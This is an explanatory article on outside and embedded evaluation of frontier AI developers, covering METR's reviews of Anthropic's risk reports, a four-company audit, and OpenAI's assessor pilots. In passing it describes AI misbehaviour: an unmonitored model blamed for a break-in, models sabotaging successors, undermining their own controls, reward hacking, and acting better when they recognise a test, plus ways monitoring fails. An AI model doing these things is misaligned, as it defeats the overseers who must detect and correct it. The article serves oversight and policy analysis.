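The model responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased one that nobody at OpenAI was monitoring, so more time with a release candidate would not have helped outside testers prevent it. To find such a weakness before it causes harm, an outsider has to examine how the developer works as well as what its models can do.

Until recently, developers mostly invited outsiders to test models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered subjects such as deception, hacking and planning laboratory work.

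Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out three weaknesses in testing only the final version, shortly before release. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before then, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, including whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it. And a model that recognises a test may behave better in the test than in normal use.

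Brundage and co-authors from more than two dozen organisations (2026) propose "frontier AI auditing", in which outsiders use private information to check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. METR has come closest to doing this, first by reviewing what Anthropic wrote about its own risks and later by working inside the company.

### METR's verdicts on Anthropic's Risk Report

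An early example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. A reviewer has to judge both whether the company's conclusion is right and whether its evidence supports that conclusion, because a company can reach the right conclusion for bad reasons. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

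METR published two reviews of Anthropic's next Risk Report, from August 2026. The first, on 20 October, covered misalignment, where Anthropic had rated the risk "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

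This matters because capabilities are growing quickly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims, a 1% chance that it could then act on them unnoticed, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 0.05%. If the next model is capable enough to raise the chance of acting unnoticed to 50%, the overall risk becomes 2.5%, fifty times as high, even though its alignment and the safeguards are no worse.

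Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the methods behind the report would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, which is a good argument for letting outsiders read the full version.

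Anthropic had the right to veto this review or remove any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after the company's comments, and none of the changes affected its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, especially since it was critical. But a veto right still makes published reviews as a whole harder to interpret, because readers may never hear about a review that a company blocked.

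The second review, on 5 November, covered automated research and drew on much more information. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other unpublished data. METR also wrote a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

| | 20 October review | 5 November review |
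|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's claim | The risk from misalignment is low | The risk from automated research is low |
| What METR saw | The internal Risk Report | A private version of the report and extensive other data |
| Anthropic's control | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
| METR's verdict | Probably right, mainly because capabilities were limited | Right, but the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |

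In the companion study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how one company speeds up its research could help others do the same. But almost any good evidence on this subject would raise the same concern, so heavy redactions are likely whoever does the review.

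The November terms did let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see how much is missing, but they can't repeat METR's reasoning. Even with the evidence, they would have trouble, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Both reviews concern the models that Anthropic had by 15 July, but METR gave its verdicts more than three months later. By then, according to its publications list, METR had tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, before that model's release. The companion study partly makes up for this delay by describing the company as it was in October.

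The reviews have still given the public information it would not otherwise have. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the companion study had prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. Some people in the field called for new regulation in response.

### One audit of four companies

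A reviewer who starts from a company's own argument can easily miss a danger that the company has not considered. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR designed its own assessment and applied it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It looked at the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally, in four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also supplied private information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing.
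2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company approved the private information that METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report on the industry, which the companies had no right to block.

METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. This schedule avoids the rush before a launch and lets METR cover models that the public may never use. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

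The pilot gave companies several ways to avoid embarrassment, which METR openly describes. A company could leave without public notice at any time before it approved a disclosure, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove private details. METR mentioned a removal only when it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

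METR also wanted to stay on good terms with the companies. It rarely pushed back on redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is good practice whatever the motive, but avoiding comparisons is a greater loss because a customer or regulator would want to know which of the four companies had the worst controls.

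A commenter on METR's newsletter wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was a fair description in May. Four months later, two chief executives publicly promised to give evaluators access, which made refusing more awkward for their companies.

### The pledges of September 2026

Dario Amodei was the first to promise embedded evaluators, writing in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to them. Sam Altman followed on 12 September, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

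Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is looser than Altman's, since a company could work with an auditor without giving it anything like an employee's access.

The Hugging Face break-in had shown the drawbacks of making such arrangements late. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident in July and August. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for a substantial part of the analysis. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who already have access and know a company's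 systems could investigate the next incident faster.

Regulators already place inspectors on site in other industries, including nuclear power, banking and meat production. Working on site lets evaluators ask the engineer who built the system about a surprising result. It can also be safer for the company, which can keep its most sensitive material on its premises. METR has separately reviewed monitoring systems inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and found new weaknesses at each.

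### Anthropic's evaluators and who pays them

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six of them had moved into its offices, where they use company equipment and internal tools. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic could still have vetoed the October review of the Risk Report, which appeared five days after the announcement, because it and METR had agreed the review's terms earlier.

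A company that gives up the veto makes a real concession, because it can no longer hide an evaluator's unwelcome verdict. It can still make the verdict less convincing by removing the evidence. A good redaction clause therefore specifies what kinds of information the company may remove and allows the evaluator to tell readers when a removal matters.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It has had early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, whose staff have been affected by another developer's weak controls. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

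Accenture has the broadest published assignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead work on evaluating and red teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic will pay Accenture, which gives the firm a reason to keep its client happy. Accenture is probably too large to depend on this contract. However, it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so bad news about a leading model could hurt the rest of its business.

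Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Under a pooled system, developers might pay a fee into a common fund, and someone other than the developer would choose the evaluator. An evaluator would then not lose income for annoying one company. No such system exists yet.

A nonprofit with its own funding, such as METR, is under less pressure. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but it still depends on companies to give it access.

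### OpenAI's four pilots

On 22 September, OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The principles include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could use, but the delay needs a firm limit. Otherwise, a company that is slow to fix a problem could also keep it secret for longer.

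On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will study whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. It will study how well these tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.
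- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It has preliminarily agreed to assess the monitoring as well.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems.

These projects cover training and internal use, the parts of OpenAI's work where its controls failed in 2026. None deals specifically with images, sound or video. If Sora were still running, its users would learn little from these projects about whether its filters worked.

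METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. Choosing the largest run was sensible because it is likely to produce the most capable model, although an accident can also happen in a smaller run.

Goodfire's role is more like a supplier's than an auditor's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it to contract work but welcomes the extra help. The post also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire plans to publish what it learns, but OpenAI's reported interest in buying the company means it is not an obvious choice to judge OpenAI.

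#### What assessors can publish

Apollo Research will write two reports covering its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to discuss the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

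Conversations with staff come under a stricter rule. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It must either establish the fact independently, perhaps from system logs, or ask OpenAI for a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from office rumours and Apollo from repeating a mistake, but it could also keep a true account out of the report if there were no logs and OpenAI would not confirm it.

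Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and a place to work. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI granted.

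Transluce controls what its report says, with two exceptions. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other private information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. The second restriction is more damaging, because access to unreleased models is one of the main reasons for putting an assessor inside a company. The public will learn what Transluce found about released models, which outsiders could already study to some extent.

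The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, unfiltered by OpenAI's managers, and has the power to act on them. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions from its contact at OpenAI to executives and then to the committee. If that is not enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. For now, this access to the committee is the strongest part of the arrangement.

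### Less than an employee's access

Transluce, one of OpenAI's own assessors, states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its agreement with the critics settles part of the argument about whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow assignments and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

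This last restriction matters most when employees have bad news to report. An employee who thinks a manager has ignored a danger is unlikely to tell an assessor if the company will hear about the conversation first. OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers gave staff further reason to be careful. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

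Assessors could find a different kind of problem by reading Slack. A monitor's records show what it flagged, but they may not show that the team reading the flags was two weeks behind, or that staff had agreed to ignore a certain type of alarm. People mention such things in everyday messages. An assessor who has to request documents one at a time would need to suspect the problem before asking about it.

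OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The resources offered include source code, training data and saved copies of models, which outsiders have rarely seen.

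Mowshowitz thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge, and notes that OpenAI mentions only the Accord in its announcement. He was still glad to see the pilots, since nobody had forced OpenAI to invite anyone. Both points are fair, because a six-week pilot is a sensible way to begin something new but is not what Altman promised.

#### Why developers set limits

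Developers have legitimate worries about letting outsiders work among their staff. An evaluator might come across trade secrets unrelated to the assessment. A finding could damage the company's reputation or lead to a lawsuit. Employees also have to spend time answering questions when they could be doing their own safety work.

Evaluators can also be a security risk, because a group that holds secrets from several competing developers is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident.

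Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company can manage these risks by vetting evaluators, supervising them, limiting what they take off the premises, and making them wait before joining a rival. The headings in OpenAI's rules cover similar subjects, including a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Most of these measures control where information goes rather than which questions an evaluator may ask. If an evaluator must work on a company laptop in a company office, the risk of a leak is already much lower, which weakens the case for hiding monitoring records or staff discussions from them. The developers have a stronger case for limiting what is published, since attackers can read a public report too.

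### Proposed standards for auditors

Charnock and colleagues published their recommendations on 21 September, after the pledges but before either company had announced its full arrangements. METR's role at Anthropic is closer to those recommendations than the pilots at OpenAI are.

| | GovAI's proposal | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuous | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
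| Access | Equal to staff who do similar work | Like an employee's | Selected models, data and staff | Selected models, tests and records |
| Public reports | Detailed, at least every three months | Results of risk assessments | Two reports | One final report |
| Main limit on publication | Narrow right to redact sensitive information | Some required redactions, no veto | Redactions; staff discussions need confirmation | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

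The GovAI paper would also require companies to justify refusals. An evaluator would get any information it requested unless the company had, and shared, a specific reason to refuse. By contrast, OpenAI decides which of Transluce's requests to grant. The promise to publish refusals may discourage unreasonable ones, but Transluce would still lack any important document that OpenAI withheld.

Continuous access matters because a company can prepare for a scheduled review and change its controls the day after it ends. Suppose a company leaves its monitoring in poor condition for ten months of the year. An evaluator who visits for six weeks on an announced date will probably find the monitoring in good order, while one with continuous access would notice the problem within days. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments, at a time of the evaluator's choosing, as another option.

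Brundage and co-authors propose four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Transluce's six-week assessment would be near the bottom of this scale. Companies can now use the term "embedded assessment" for both a short, narrow visit and a permanent inspection, and labels for each level could prevent this.

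The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under, which will make its pilot easier to compare with others. OpenAI approves the assessors and controls their access, and these two conditions deserve close attention. Disclosing them does not fix the weakness, but it helps readers judge how far to rely on the findings.

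In September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Less than two months later, it accepted what it calls "scoped rules of access" and named the project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations. It may have judged that limited access, with the right to explain the limits, was better than waiting. This risks leading other developers to treat the weaker terms as normal.

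None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a release or a training run, and GovAI's paper does not propose such a veto. It recommends that a named senior employee be accountable for the company's response, and that the company publish a plan for the recommendations it accepts. It also recommends taking serious unresolved concerns to an oversight body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government if the company's own bodies fail to deal with them. Going to a government would be especially useful when the board sides with the chief executive against the evaluator.

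Some outside checks are becoming compulsory. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with its rules on safety frameworks, according to Charnock and colleagues. Such an audit can show whether a company did what it promised, but a company that promised very little could still pass. In its October review, METR had the harder task of judging whether Anthropic's evidence was good enough to support its claim about the risk.
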